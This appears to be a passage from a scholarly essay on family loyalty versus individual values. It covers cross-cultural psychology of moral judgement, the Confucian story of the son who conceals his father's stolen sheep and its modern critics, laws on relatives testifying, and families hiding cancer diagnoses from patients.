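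People in the 27 countries rated items but did not rank them. Ko and colleagues asked a different group, 3,214 adults, to rank ten goals by importance in their current lives. Long-term bonds with partners, children and relatives ranked highest, and finding a new partner ranked last. But these adults came from a population interested in life coaching, their average age was 47, and most were women with a partner or children, so their ranking cannot represent the 27 societies.

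In the international ratings, people placed caring for relatives about 1.6 standard deviations above finding a partner. Ko, Pick and colleagues (2021) recalculated this figure in *Corrigendum* after finding coding errors in the Spanish data. Across several pooled samples, even single people rated caring for their family one standard deviation above finding a partner. Pick (2022) found the same preference during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people also put family motives above avoiding disease.

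Ko and colleagues criticise social and evolutionary psychologists for writing at length about attraction and the choice of a partner but much less about ties among relatives, and they include their own papers and textbook in the criticism. They think this happened partly because university researchers mostly study undergraduates, who are at an age when finding a partner matters. It is also much easier to study one person's judgements than a couple or a family, which need larger samples and more complicated statistics. This is good evidence for the critics of "human values", because the habit of studying people one at a time seems to have influenced which goods psychologists investigated. But Ko and colleagues' criticism applies only to social and evolutionary psychology, since developmental and clinical psychologists have studied parents and children for generations.

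The results also help the daughter less than they may appear to, because Ko and colleagues mainly compared family with mating and did not ask anyone to choose between a mother and a career. In another study they describe, 565 people imagined what they would be doing if they were pursuing different kinds of well-being. Status was the most important goal for realising their full potential, and family care and keeping a partner were not very important. But both mattered more than seeking a new partner when people thought about finding meaning in life. A survey about self-fulfilment and a survey about meaning could therefore give opposite impressions of the same people.

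### Autonomy, community and divinity

People may value their families without thinking that they owe them anything, so a survey of values can miss duties. In a 1987 study, the American anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller compared moral judgements in Bhubaneswar, a temple city in eastern India, and Hyde Park, a district of Chicago. They presented adults and children with 39 cases. In one, the eldest son has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. Brahman respondents ranked this among the most serious wrongs on the list, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

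Shweder later sorted the reasons people gave into three ethics. The ethic of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice, and protects people as individuals with their own preferences. The ethic of community concerns duty, loyalty and hierarchy, and treats a person as the holder of a role, such as eldest son, in a group with its own history and standing. The ethic of divinity concerns purity, sin and the sacred order. Shweder thought that people everywhere could draw on all three but that societies developed them unevenly. Educated Americans had specialised in autonomy, and a psychologist from that group might easily mistake it for the whole of morality.

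Elliot Turiel and colleagues, who study moral development, objected that Shweder had mistaken a disagreement about facts for one about morality. The Brahmans believed that the son's behaviour would endanger his father's soul. Anyone in Chicago who shared that belief would also condemn the son for harming his father.

Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias tested this in 1993 by asking 360 adults and children, rich and poor, in Brazil and the United States about stories in which nobody came to harm. In one story, a son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, but does not go because he is busy. Students at elite universities tended to treat such acts as matters of custom or personal choice. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them, and their emotional reactions predicted condemnation better than any harm they claimed to see. The results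 support Shweder against Turiel, but they also make the contrast between nations less clear, because judgements differed by class and education within each country.

### Moral foundations

Haidt later developed moral foundations theory with Craig Joseph, Jesse Graham and others. According to the theory, moral judgement grows out of several intuitive concerns that have an evolved basis and that cultures develop further. The theory's first questionnaire covered five of these concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Haidt and Graham called care and fairness "individualizing", because they protect individuals, and called the other three "binding", because they hold groups together.

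Respondents to that questionnaire rate how relevant certain considerations are to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether somebody suffered or showed a lack of loyalty. They also rate how far they agree with statements, such as that people should be loyal to family members who have done something wrong. In studies that Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek published in 2009, political liberals relied mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave the five concerns more equal weight. Many of the participants were volunteers on a research website, where researchers can reach thousands of people inexpensively but cannot sample the public well.

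If liberals write most lists of human values, and liberals lean towards the individualizing concerns, the lists may lean that way too. This is probably the best psychological argument that "human values" favour the individual. But the word "individualizing" is easy to misread, because someone can score high on these concerns and be entirely unselfish. Care is about other people's suffering, so a daughter who gives up a job to nurse her mother is acting on it. Her choice would count as binding only if she acted from obedience, loyalty to the family as a group, or a sense that its bonds are sacred. A selfish man can also score high on authority, a binding concern, because he enjoys having it.

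In 2020, Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier examined the questionnaire in 27 countries and found that its five-part structure did not fit the answers adequately. Kurt Gray and colleagues raise a more basic objection, arguing that all moral judgement rests on perceived harm, so that people condemn disloyalty or impurity because they see a victim. If they are right, the division between individualizing and binding concerns describes the situations people have in mind rather than separate moral faculties.

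Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others published a revised questionnaire in 2023, based on data from 25 populations. They divided fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match what people contribute). Both had been part of the individualizing group, but American conservatives tend to endorse proportionality more than liberals do, so the moral concerns no longer fit neatly into the two old groups.

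The revision also dropped the item about loyalty to relatives who have done wrong. The loyalty items now mention one's country, one's community and a sports team. Parents appear under authority, in a statement that obeying them is a virtue. A man who would go to prison to protect his brother but feels nothing for his country's flag might therefore get a low score for loyalty.

### Helping family and helping the group

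Oliver Scott Curry, a British researcher, thinks this mistake follows from the theory behind the questionnaire. He sees morality as a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and family and group pose different problems. Relatives share genes, so evolution favours helping them even when the helper loses something by it. Unrelated members of a group cooperate because each gains by working with the others. A soldier who hides his deserting brother helps his family but betrays his group, and Curry's theory has separate rules for family and group.

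Curry proposed seven rules in all: people should help their family, help their group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed goods fairly and respect other people's property. In 2019 he, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for these rules in anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies from a standard sample designed to cover distinct cultures around the world. They found 962 passages containing a moral judgement on one of the seven kinds of behaviour. In 961, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could count as an admirable show of dominance.

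For this study, Curry and colleagues relied on anthropologists' records of each community's moral outlook, so the critics' complaint about questioning people one at a time does not apply. But some of the anthropologists may have listened mainly to elders and chiefs, who have reasons to praise deference. The researchers also searched only for behaviour that their theory had picked out, so they could not have discovered a moral rule unrelated to cooperation. Many societies condemn certain foods, for instance, and defenders of moral foundations theory regard purity as a concern in its own right. Not all seven rules appeared in every society's records, though Curry and colleagues attribute the gaps to thin records.

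The nearly unanimous result also doesn't show which values take priority. Sixty societies can agree that helping one's family and helping one's group are both good while disagreeing about what the deserter's brother should do. Curry, Matthew Jones Chesters and Caspar Van Lissa came closer to measuring priorities in a questionnaire they published the same year. Its items on family and on group formed separate clusters, as the theory predicted. One family item is a rule about priorities: "You should always put the interests of your family first." The daughter could agree with it and still take the job, if her parents want her wages more than her company.

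## Should a son report his father's theft? Confucian family loyalty against public duty

The rule that people should put their family's interests first is easiest to accept when it harms nobody outside the family. In the best-known Chinese argument about the rule, a father has stolen a neighbour's sheep. The *Analects*, a collection of the sayings of Confucius (551–479 BC), tells of a governor who boasted that a man in his district was so upright that he testified against his own father for the theft. Confucius answered that people in his part of the country had a different idea of uprightness. Fathers there covered up for their sons, and sons for their fathers. "Uprightness is to be found in this", he added, in James Legge's translation (Chinese Text Project, *Zi Lu*).

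In this conversation Confucius sides with the family against an official, although some modern governments have invoked him in support of the nation. It is uncertain whether he said this. In *The Analects of Confucius*, Eno (2015) explains that the *Analects* took shape over two or three centuries and is not a reliable record of his words.

### Why the son keeps quiet

Commentators disagree about the meaning of two key verbs. The verb for what the father did may mean only that he kept a stray sheep without looking for its owner. The verb for what the son does, *yin*, can mean hiding something or just not mentioning it. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, prefers the second meaning of *yin*. On his reading, the upright son neither volunteers what he knows nor obstructs the investigation.

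Many defenders of Confucius appeal to sincerity. The governor calls a man upright if he treats his father like any other thief, while Confucius, on this reading, calls a man upright if he acts on the love he feels. This explains why Confucius uses the word "upright", but sincere feelings can lead people to do wrong, and if every thief's family acted on them, thieves would go unpunished. Other defenders cite a passage that describes filial piety as the root of love for everyone else. They argue that without filial piety, this wider love would die out. Critics reply that filial piety can itself be flawed and need correcting.

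Fan Zhongxin argues more modestly that neither law nor morality should demand what most people cannot do. Huang points out that if reporting one's father were merely too hard for most people, a son who managed it would deserve special praise, and Confucius gives him none. A later version of the story supplies a reason for this. The son reports his father, offers to take the punishment himself, and then asks the officials who in the state would be safe if they punished a man so honest and so filial. They let him off, and Confucius remarks that the son has used one father to earn two reputations. But this version makes the son too easy to fault, since a son might report his father just because he thinks stealing is wrong.

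Huang argues that keeping quiet in public helps the son correct his father. Classical writers applied the word for "upright" to people who straighten what is crooked. In the *Analects*, Confucius tells children to object gently when their parents do wrong, and to remain respectful if the parents do not listen. If a son exposes his father, the father will resent him and stop listening. So the son says nothing in public and presses his father at home to return the sheep, as many times as it takes. The officials can still investigate and may punish the father, but Confucius thought that punishment deters people without teaching them shame.

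This is the most attractive reading because it gives the owner some chance of getting the sheep back. However, Confucius does not mention correction in his reply to the governor, and the passage Huang uses to fill this gap is open to dispute. Some commentators take it to mean that children should eventually give way to their parents. The reading also depends on the father being open to persuasion. If he keeps refusing, the son must keep trying while the owner goes without the sheep, though the son could help the owner more by quietly paying for it.

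Two other readings are bolder. Liao Mingchun takes *yin* to stand for a similar character connected with a frame for straightening bent wood, so that fathers and sons "rectify" each other. This removes the scandal rather too neatly, since Confucius is answering a boast about bearing witness, and the natural contrast with that is silence. In Liang Tao's reading, the son confesses to the theft himself, as an ancient text on bamboo strips tells children to take the blame when their parents will not listen. This gives the owner a culprit, but the officials punish an innocent man on false evidence.

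On Huang's reading, the son protects his father's character, which belongs to one person, rather than the family's name. A normative individualist could accept that, provided that the loss to the owner of the stolen property also counts.

### The ruler who carried his father to the sea

A student asked Mencius, the leading Confucian of the fourth century BC, about a harder case, in which the father of Shun, a legendary ruler and model of filial piety, had murdered a man. According to the Chinese Text Project's *Jin Xin I*, Mencius replied that the minister of justice, Gao Yao, would simply have arrested the father. The student asked whether Shun would have forbidden it. Mencius said that he could not, because Gao Yao had received the law from a proper source. Shun would instead have cast the kingdom aside like a worn-out sandal, secretly carried his father away on his back and lived with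 him by the sea, cheerful for the rest of his life.

This answer preserves a good deal of public duty. Shun may not use his office to stop the arrest or stay in office while he defies the law, and Gao Yao must pursue the ruler's father as he would anyone else's. But the murderer escapes, the dead man's children get no justice and Shun's subjects lose a good ruler overnight. The case also fits badly with the idea that a filial son never obstructs the authorities, since Shun removes the suspect. Huang suggests that exile punishes Shun and gives him years to reform his father, but concedes that Mencius mentions no such reform.

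In Chinese legend, Shun's father once set fire to a granary while Shun was on the roof, so Shun's devotion to him cannot be gratitude for good treatment. By Shun's standard, Betty, the Singaporean woman whose abusive mother claimed maintenance from her, would owe her mother everything.

Philosophers disagree about whether Mencius thought Shun was right. *What Is Shun's Awful Family Doing in the Mencius?*, a blog discussion of Chinese philosophy, contrasts two views. On one, Shun finds a way to act correctly both as a son and as a ruler. On the other, strong feeling leads even an exemplary person to do wrong, despite any amount of moral training. *Ambivalence of Family and Disunity of Virtue* offers a third view, that Mencius sometimes saw the claims of family and politics as impossible to weigh against each other, so Shun can protect his father only by sacrificing himself. This third view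 is hard to reconcile with Mencius's description of Shun as happy and no longer thinking of the kingdom he gave up.

Huang retells a grimmer story about Shi She, a minister in the ancient state of Chu. Shi chased a murderer, discovered that it was his father and let him go. He then had himself locked up and sent word to the king that he deserved to die, because he could not arrest his father without being unfilial or ignore the law without being disloyal. The king was willing to pardon him, but Shi killed himself. Unlike Shun, he accepted that he should answer to the law for protecting his father, though his death did nothing for the victim's family.

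### Liu Qingping's charge of corruption

In the early 2000s the Chinese philosopher Liu Qingping argued that such stories teach officials to be corrupt. He added a third, in which Shun gives his vicious brother Xiang a territory to rule because a ruler's brother should not be a commoner. In each story, as Liu sees it, somebody gives a relative an undeserved benefit and an outsider suffers for it.

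One of Liu's opponents had supposed that the sheep came from a rich landowner. Liu (2009) answers in *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?* that it might equally have been all that a poor family owned. In his modern version of the Shun story, an official embezzles public money to send his children to a university abroad, then resigns and joins them in America, where he lives harmlessly. If Shun did right, it is hard to see what is wrong with this official's retirement. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the official committed the crime himself and Shun did not, but it works well against an official who runs away with a guilty father.

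Liu thinks people may favour their relatives when deciding whom to help, but not by harming somebody else. He says that if his mother and a stranger were both drowning, he may save his mother first, but he may not push the stranger under to reach her. His supreme principle is to harm no one and to benefit human beings. This principle settles the case of the stolen sheep less clearly than he thinks, because the father did the harm and the son only fails to undo it. Liu needs a further premise, that a son who could easily help the victim and keeps silent shares in the wrong. Many people would accept that premise if the father had committed murder, but would hesitate if he had stolen a sheep.

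Guo Qiyong, a historian of Chinese philosophy, defends the tradition in *More Than For The Sake of Defense* (2009). He argues that people first learn to love others by loving their family, and that corruption requires power, which the sheep thief and his son do not have. His best argument is that the principle letting relatives conceal one another's offences marks out a private space that the state may not enter. The Legalists, the Confucians' early rivals, saw family love as a threat to order, and their harshest laws punished the relatives of offenders. Confucians used the principle to resist such laws.

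In 1970 a Chinese teenager named Zhang Hongbing denounced his mother for criticising Mao Zedong at home, and the authorities executed her within months. As an adult he publicly repented. Confucius's rule would have saved her. But a rule that protects families from a cruel government also shields them when they rob a neighbour, as in the case of the sheep. Liu's argument is strongest when the relative holds public office, and Guo's when the law is unjust or the penalty savage. Some of Confucius's defenders note that a thief in his time might have lost a hand or a foot.

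In *Do filial values corrupt?*, Sarkissian reviews five comparisons, each covering 37 to 50 countries, to see whether family loyalty makes a country more corrupt. In three of them, collectivism did not predict how corrupt people perceived a country to be, while one found a link. In the fifth, the only cultural value that predicted corruption among the more collectivist countries was an emphasis on wealth and assertiveness. Sarkissian concludes that Liu's claim lacks direct support.

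That is fair, but the evidence does not rule out that family loyalty encourages corruption. These comparisons used Geert Hofstede's national scores, which do not measure duties to relatives. Most of them also linked corruption to "power distance", people's acceptance of unequal power, which Sarkissian himself treats as a stand-in for filial deference. Seymour Martin Lipset and Gabriel Lenz measured family loyalty more directly in 2000, partly by whether people thought children must love and respect their parents whatever their faults. Countries with stronger family loyalty by this measure had more perceived corruption. But corruption may instead strengthen family loyalty, since people who cannot trust officials have good reason to rely on relatives.

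### Euthyphro prosecutes his father

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, written about a century after Confucius died, a son does what the governor admired. A labourer on the family's land had killed one of their slaves in a drunken rage. Euthyphro's father tied the man up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask a religious authority what to do. The man died of cold and hunger before the messenger returned, and Euthyphro is prosecuting his father for murder.

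Euthyphro's relatives are furious that he is prosecuting his father for murder. Socrates is astonished, and assumes that the victim must have been a relative, since Euthyphro would surely not prosecute his father for the sake of an outsider. Euthyphro finds this distinction ridiculous. He says that all that matters is whether the killer acted justly, and that anyone who knowingly lives with a murderer shares in the pollution.

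Socrates never tells Euthyphro to drop the case. He asks how Euthyphro can be so sure that prosecuting his father is pious, and Euthyphro fails to produce a definition of piety that survives questioning. Plato exposes the son's overconfidence without deciding what he should do. Euthyphro's position also differs from that of the son in the *Analects*. Athens had no public prosecutor, and a victim's relatives normally brought homicide charges, so a hired man might have nobody to bring them. The labourer's death may go unprosecuted if Euthyphro keeps quiet, whereas the owner of the stolen sheep can still go to the governor without the son's help.

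### Whom to save from a fire

The English philosopher William Godwin gave the most famous modern statement of Euthyphro's view that it makes no difference whose father or whose victim is involved. In *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793), he imagined a fire in the palace of Archbishop Fénelon, with time to save only the archbishop or his chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon, who was about to write a book that would benefit thousands of readers. He thought the choice should be the same even if the chambermaid were the rescuer's wife or mother, and asked what magic there was in the word "my".

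Godwin is right that being somebody's mother does not make a woman's life worth more to the world, but it doesn't follow that this worth is the only reason a rescuer may act on. A son who leaves his mother in the fire to save someone for the book he will write has betrayed her, even if the book is good. By 1799 Godwin himself was writing that private affections were compatible with a strong sense of justice.

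Bernard Williams went further in a 1976 essay. He considered a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. Some philosophers would have him reason that she is his wife and that morality permits a man to save his wife in such situations. Williams replied that this gives him "one thought too many", and that his wife might have hoped the thought of her would be enough.

Williams's argument is persuasive as an account of love, but it is much less helpful to the sheep thief's son. Unlike the stranger in Williams's example, who has no complaint against the wife, the owner of the sheep has a complaint against the father, so a son who stops to think about the owner has not had "one thought too many". Williams also did not claim that love makes every act on a relative's behalf permissible.

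Some philosophers have tried to derive family duties from impartial ones. In the nineteenth century Henry Sidgwick pointed out that people usually know what their relatives need and are readier to provide it, so everyone does better if families look after their own. Robert Goodin argued in 1988 that special duties are a way of assigning general ones, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. This account works well for ordinary care, and it explains why the eldest daughter, rather than a passer-by, should notice that her mother has stopped eating. It fails where a nurse would do the job better, and it leaves nobody responsible for an old person who has no children. It doesn't support concealing a relative's theft, because the arrangement is supposed to serve the victim's interests too.

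Gratitude is a more personal basis for filial duty, and it explains duties to parents who no longer need much help. It cannot explain duties to parents who abused their children, and it hardly justifies a son in repaying his father at the expense of the sheep's owner. Simon Keller proposed in 2006 that grown children owe their parents goods that the parents could get from nobody else, such as the pleasure of a child's company. Huang's private correction is a good of this kind, since the father may listen to his son when he would listen to no one else. Keller's account therefore supports talking to the father, but it supports not reporting him only while the talking has some chance of working.

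Brian Barry's *Justice as Impartiality* (1995) argues that rules should be impartial but should leave people free to be partial within them. On this view, a rule that excuses children from testifying against their parents is justified if everyone could reasonably accept it. The owner of the sheep has a father too, and might accept it for small thefts that a court can prove in other ways. He would be unlikely to accept it for murder, or for crimes inside the home where the only witnesses are relatives. This is the most successful of the impartial arguments, although it justifies only a limited permission to stay silent. Confucius seems to have thought that a good son would want to stay silent with or without permission.

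### What courts ask of relatives

Imperial Chinese law turned this permission to conceal into a duty. An edict of 66 BC protected children who hid their parents' crimes. The seventh-century Tang code let members of a household conceal one another's offences, except the gravest crimes against the state, such as rebellion. It also prescribed strangulation for a child who accused a parent, even truthfully, as the governor's upright man had done.

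The People's Republic abandoned these rules but later restored a small part of them. In March 2012 the National People's Congress amended the Criminal Procedure Law so that judges could force reluctant witnesses to appear in court, but exempted the defendant's spouse, parents and children. The exemption does not cover siblings or grandparents. Another article still obliges everyone with knowledge of a case to testify, so the police may question a daughter at the station, and prosecutors may read her statement aloud at a trial she does not attend. The criminal law on harbouring offenders has no exception for relatives, so Shun would be committing a crime by helping his father flee.

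The 2013 trial of the politician Bo Xilai showed that the exemption, which has Confucian roots, protects the witness rather than the accused. Prosecutors used recorded and written testimony against him from his wife, Gu Kailai. Bo wanted to challenge her in court, but she declined to appear and the judges could not compel her.

Guo says that modern legal systems do not oblige family members to testify against each other. That is roughly true of Germany, where spouses, parents, children, siblings and several other relatives may refuse to testify. If they refuse at the trial, prosecutors generally cannot read out what they told the police earlier. German law also does not punish people for helping a relative escape justice.

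The United States and England mainly protect spouses from having to testify against each other, not parents and children. In *Trammel v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a husband or wife may refuse to testify against the other in a federal criminal case, but that the accused cannot stop a willing spouse from testifying. A separate privilege covers confidential conversations between them. Most American courts recognise no equivalent for parents and children, and in 1998 prosecutors investigating President Bill Clinton made Monica Lewinsky's mother testify about her daughter. In England and Wales, prosecutors cannot usually compel a defendant's spouse to give evidence, but they can if the charge is an assault on that spouse or a violent or sexual offence against a child. They can compel a defendant's son whatever the charge.

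English and American law therefore allows some family loyalty at the public's expense, but mainly between spouses. A Confucian might reasonably call this an individualist's idea of the family, since marriage is the one family tie that people choose.

### Would people report someone close to them?

Psychologists have tested Fan's claim that most people could not do what the governor praised. *Punish or Protect?* (Weidman, Sowden and colleagues, 2019) reports ten studies with 2,847 participants. In the basic design, people named somebody close to them or somebody distant, then imagined seeing that person commit an offence and being asked about it by a police officer. They consistently expected to protect those close to them more than those distant from them, and the difference was larger for more serious offences, such as major thefts. Many justified protecting the offender by saying they would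 deal with that person themselves, which is nearly what Huang's filial son intends.

Participants were less protective when they thought about the situation in the third person, as if it were happening to somebody else. Warren, who edits the British Psychological Society's research digest, cautions that participants were only predicting their behaviour and may have underestimated how readily they would lie to the police. *When the Ones We Love Misbehave* partly addresses this limitation, because participants in two of its four studies described wrongs that people around them had actually committed. They judged people close to them more leniently and had less desire to punish them, but felt worse about themselves.

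*The Relational Nature of Punishment* (2026) reports five further experiments, with 2,170 participants, on how people want to see offenders punished. For offences of varying seriousness, people wanted the authorities to punish someone close to them less than someone distant, but they were more willing to confront and punish the close person themselves. So people do combine silence in public with reproach in private. None of these experiments shows whether the reproach works, which matters to the owner of the stolen sheep.

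Nearly all of the earlier research took place in the United States. Baldwin, Berg and colleagues compared Americans with Japanese in *Culture Shapes Moral Reasoning About Close Others*, which reports four studies with 2,688 participants. In the first, 361 Americans and 336 Japanese rated how likely they were to report the offender. The researchers then reversed the scale, so that 6 meant the strongest tendency to protect the offender.

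| | Close person | Distant person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4.51 | 3.45 | 1.06 |
| Japanese | 3.56 | 3.15 | 0.41 |

Both groups favoured people close to them, but the Americans did so far more. The Americans also tended to say that keeping quiet was loyal, while the Japanese were more likely to say that it was loyal to tell the officer. The American answers are closer to Confucius's position and the Japanese answers to the governor's. These were convenience samples from online platforms. The close person could also be a friend or a partner, so the figures do not measure loyalty to parents in particular.

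Psychologists usually class Japan as the more collectivist country, so a critic who treats family and community as one thing would expect Japanese people to shield their own. Baldwin and colleagues attribute the difference to Japanese participants' greater concern for how a crime affects society. When they made the participants themselves the victims in the fourth study, so that society had little at stake, the difference between the two countries disappeared.

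## Who decides for a cancer patient: the patient or the family

In many hospitals, relatives hide the truth from a patient to protect her. For example, a scan shows that a woman's cancer has spread to her liver, and her children hear about it before she does. They ask the oncologist to tell her that she has an inflammation, and offer to decide about treatment themselves. The son who kept quiet about a stolen sheep hid the truth from officials for his father's sake, but here no outsider loses anything. The arguments about favouring relatives over strangers therefore hardly apply, and the dispute is over who may judge what is good for the patient.

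Hiding a cancer diagnosis from a patient can take a lot of effort. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 relatives of cancer patients in Jiangsu, a prosperous coastal province of China, for *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*. One family called the tumour a lump and asked the doctor to do the same, because the patient trusted the doctor more. Another described chemotherapy as medicine to help the body recover. One relative promised their mother that she would recover after surgery, while a sister went out to "buy something" because her tears would have given them away.

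Such requests also occur outside China. CancerNetwork describes the case of Mrs K. M., a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother with advanced pancreatic cancer. Her family want her husband and his rabbi to decide what she should know, but when they are out of the room she repeatedly tells a junior doctor that she wants to be informed. *Communication with cancer patients* reports that 81 of 127 family carers in Iran said nobody had ever talked to the patient about the cancer.

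### How American doctors changed their minds

Mainstream medical ethics gives the decision to the patient. Its standard textbook is *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), by the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who set out four principles: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. On their account, people act autonomously when they act intentionally, with understanding, and free from controlling influences. Consent to treatment therefore requires the doctor to explain the facts and the patient to understand them and agree freely. A cancer patient who thinks she has an inflammation cannot consent to chemotherapy in this sense, even if she signs a consent form. Her relatives may advise her, but they decide for her only if she becomes unable to decide for herself.

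Doctors in the United States adopted this view recently. In a 1961 questionnaire, 90 per cent of the doctors who replied preferred not to tell a patient about a cancer diagnosis. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack, Plumer and colleagues, 1979) reports that when the same questionnaire was sent to 699 staff at a university hospital in 1977, 97 per cent of the 264 who answered preferred to tell. These replies cannot represent all American doctors, but the reversal is too large to be explained by sampling. Many of the doctors in 1961 worried that patients would lose hope, a worry Chinese families have now. Telling the patient is therefore a poor example of an ancient Western value.

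### What older people in Los Angeles thought

Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles County on this question. They recruited 200 from each of four ethnic groups, at 31 centres for older people in areas with similar incomes. An interviewer from the same ethnic group interviewed each person alone. All the Korean and Mexican Americans chose to answer in their native language.

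The interviewers described a patient with incurable cancer that had spread to several parts of the body. They asked whether the doctor should tell the patient about the cancer and whether the doctor should tell the family, then asked the same two questions about the news that the patient would probably die. In the last question, the patient had become very ill, and machines could prolong life for a little while but might be uncomfortable. Respondents said whether the doctor, the family or the patient should mainly decide whether to use the machines.

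| | Tell the patient about the cancer | Tell the patient that death is likely | Let the patient decide about the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African Americans | 88% | 63% | 60% |
| Mexican Americans | 65% | 48% | 41% |
| Korean Americans | 47% | 35% | 28% |

At least 90 per cent of every group wanted the doctor to tell the family, so the groups disagreed about whether the doctor should tell the patient too. Among Korean Americans, 57 per cent wanted the family to decide about life-support machines. Mexican Americans were almost evenly split, with 45 per cent for the family and 41 per cent for the patient. European and African Americans did not differ significantly on any of the three questions, and over a third of both groups did not choose the patient as the main decision-maker.

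Respondents were judging what a doctor should do for "a person", which may differ from what they would want for themselves. The question about the machines also leaves open whether the patient is still conscious, so some who chose the family may have imagined a patient who could no longer speak.

Ethnicity predicted people's answers better than age, income or schooling did, but each ethnic group was divided. Among Korean Americans, 25 per cent of those aged 81 or over wanted the doctor to tell the patient about the cancer, compared with 52 per cent of younger respondents. Among Mexican Americans, 79 per cent of those with more schooling favoured telling the patient, compared with 57 per cent of those with less. Among European Americans, 52 per cent of Jewish respondents thought the patient should hear that death was likely, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

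Blackhall and colleagues also measured acculturation, meaning how far people used English, followed English-language media and mixed with people outside their ethnic group. About a fifth of the Mexican Americans scored high. Among these high scorers, 83 per cent wanted the patient to know about the cancer and 62 per cent wanted the patient to know that death was likely, compared with 60 and 44 per cent of the low scorers. But acculturation made no significant difference to who people thought should decide. Among the high scorers, 36 per cent chose the patient, as did 42 per cent of the low scorers. Wanting patients to know the truth and wanting them to be in charge seem to be separate attitudes, although there were only about forty high scorers. Every Korean American scored low, even though two-thirds had lived in the United States for more than ten years, so the study could not make the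 same comparison for them.

### What people want when they are the patient

For *The Harms of Family-Oriented Informed Consent in Clinical Practice*, Li, Walker and Nie (2025) interviewed 13 patients, 14 family carers and 9 health professionals in Tianjin and Beijing. Most participants, when thinking as carers, considered it better for patients if the family controlled the information. But when they imagined being the patient, most people in all three groups wanted to know and to decide, explaining that they themselves were strong enough to take bad news. If their relatives think the same about themselves, families will withhold information from many people who would rather know.

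Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Information disclosure to cancer patients in Mainland China*, combined 22 studies and found a similar gap.

| | Diagnosis | Prognosis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who wanted to know | 89.6% | 81.8% |
| Families who wanted the patient to know | 50.0% | 32.4% |
| Patients who did know | 59.3% | 19.9% |

The figure in the first row may be too high. Researchers can hardly ask patients who don't know they have cancer whether they want to be told, so Li and colleagues interviewed only patients who already knew. In *To Tell or Not to Tell*, Lou and Liu (2022) surveyed 571 older adults in Shanghai and found that 34 per cent consistently favoured openness, while half had conflicting preferences. A doctor who assumed that everyone wanted the full truth would therefore be wrong about some people, though probably fewer than a doctor who assumed that no one did.

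Japan has changed almost as completely as the United States. *Communication in Cancer Care in Asia* (Mori, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 14 per cent of Japanese cancer patients were told their diagnosis in the 1980s, 74 per cent in 2012 and more than 90 per cent in 2016. Doctors are still much more reluctant to discuss death with patients. In a study of patients who died in palliative care units, doctors had explicitly told 4.8 per cent of those in Japan, 19.6 per cent in South Korea and 66.4 per cent in Taiwan that death was near. In all three places they had told more than 90 per cent of the families. Confucianism has influenced all three societies, so it cannot by itself explain a difference this large.

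### Ruiping Fan's case for family decision

The philosopher Ruiping Fan (1997) argues in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* that there are two principles of autonomy, one Western and one East Asian, with no shared core. He regards neither as a defective version of the other. Many bioethicists think instead that respect for autonomy has the same core everywhere, although its application varies with local customs. Surveys of patients' wishes do not refute Fan, because he questions whether one person's wishes should settle the matter.

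Suppose the woman with liver metastases knows her diagnosis and refuses another round of chemotherapy. Under the Western principle, as Fan describes it, she decides. What is good for her depends largely on what she wants, and the ideal is a person who can run her own life. Under the East Asian principle, she and her family decide as a unit. Some things are good for her whether or not she wants them, so her children may conclude that her refusal is a mistake and try to talk her out of it. The ideal is a family whose members depend on one another in harmony. Under this principle, a doctor who takes the question to the family is respecting the family's autonomy.

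This view directly challenges the idea that only individuals have the standing to decide. It also fits much of what happens in a serious illness. Relatives often pay for the treatment, do the nursing and live with the result, and a patient whose doctor leaves her alone with a consent form may feel deserted.

But Fan's principle does not follow from his view of what is good. Even if a longer life with her children is good for the woman whatever she thinks, somebody has to judge whether another month of chemotherapy is worth the nausea, and she knows more about the nausea than they do. Someone who believes in objective goods can also believe that adults should be free to make their own decisions, including mistaken ones.

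Concealment is harder still to defend on Fan's terms. If the patient and her relatives decide as a unit, a decision her relatives make without her knowledge is not the unit's decision. She is in the same position as the parent whose three children voted on where the parent should live. In one family that Hu and colleagues describe, the eldest uncle had the final say and opposed telling the grandmother. His youngest brother, who was paying most of the bills, agreed with him, and everybody else followed, so age and money decided the matter rather than harmonious agreement.

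Not all Confucians favour concealing the truth from patients. Hu and colleagues point out that relatives who appeal to harmony must also consider the Confucian virtues of righteousness and trustworthiness. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* mentions Chinese scholars who believe both Confucianism and traditional Chinese medical culture support telling individuals the truth.

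### Handing the decision over

Defenders of patient autonomy have a simpler answer to Fan, which is that a patient can ask her doctor to withhold the details and let her son decide. The son then acts on her authority. Beauchamp and Childress accept such arrangements because they think patients have a right to information but no duty to receive it. *Revisiting the Confucian Objections to Beauchamp and Childress' Principle of Respect* similarly argues that their principle is compatible with family decisions once somebody specifies what it requires in a given setting.

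Blackhall and colleagues recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to know about their illness and take part in decisions, or would prefer to leave this to their family. They add that insisting on patient autonomy against a patient's own deepest values would be another version of "doctor knows best". The question is routine before a scan, but asking it afterwards may reveal to the patient most of what her family wanted to hide.

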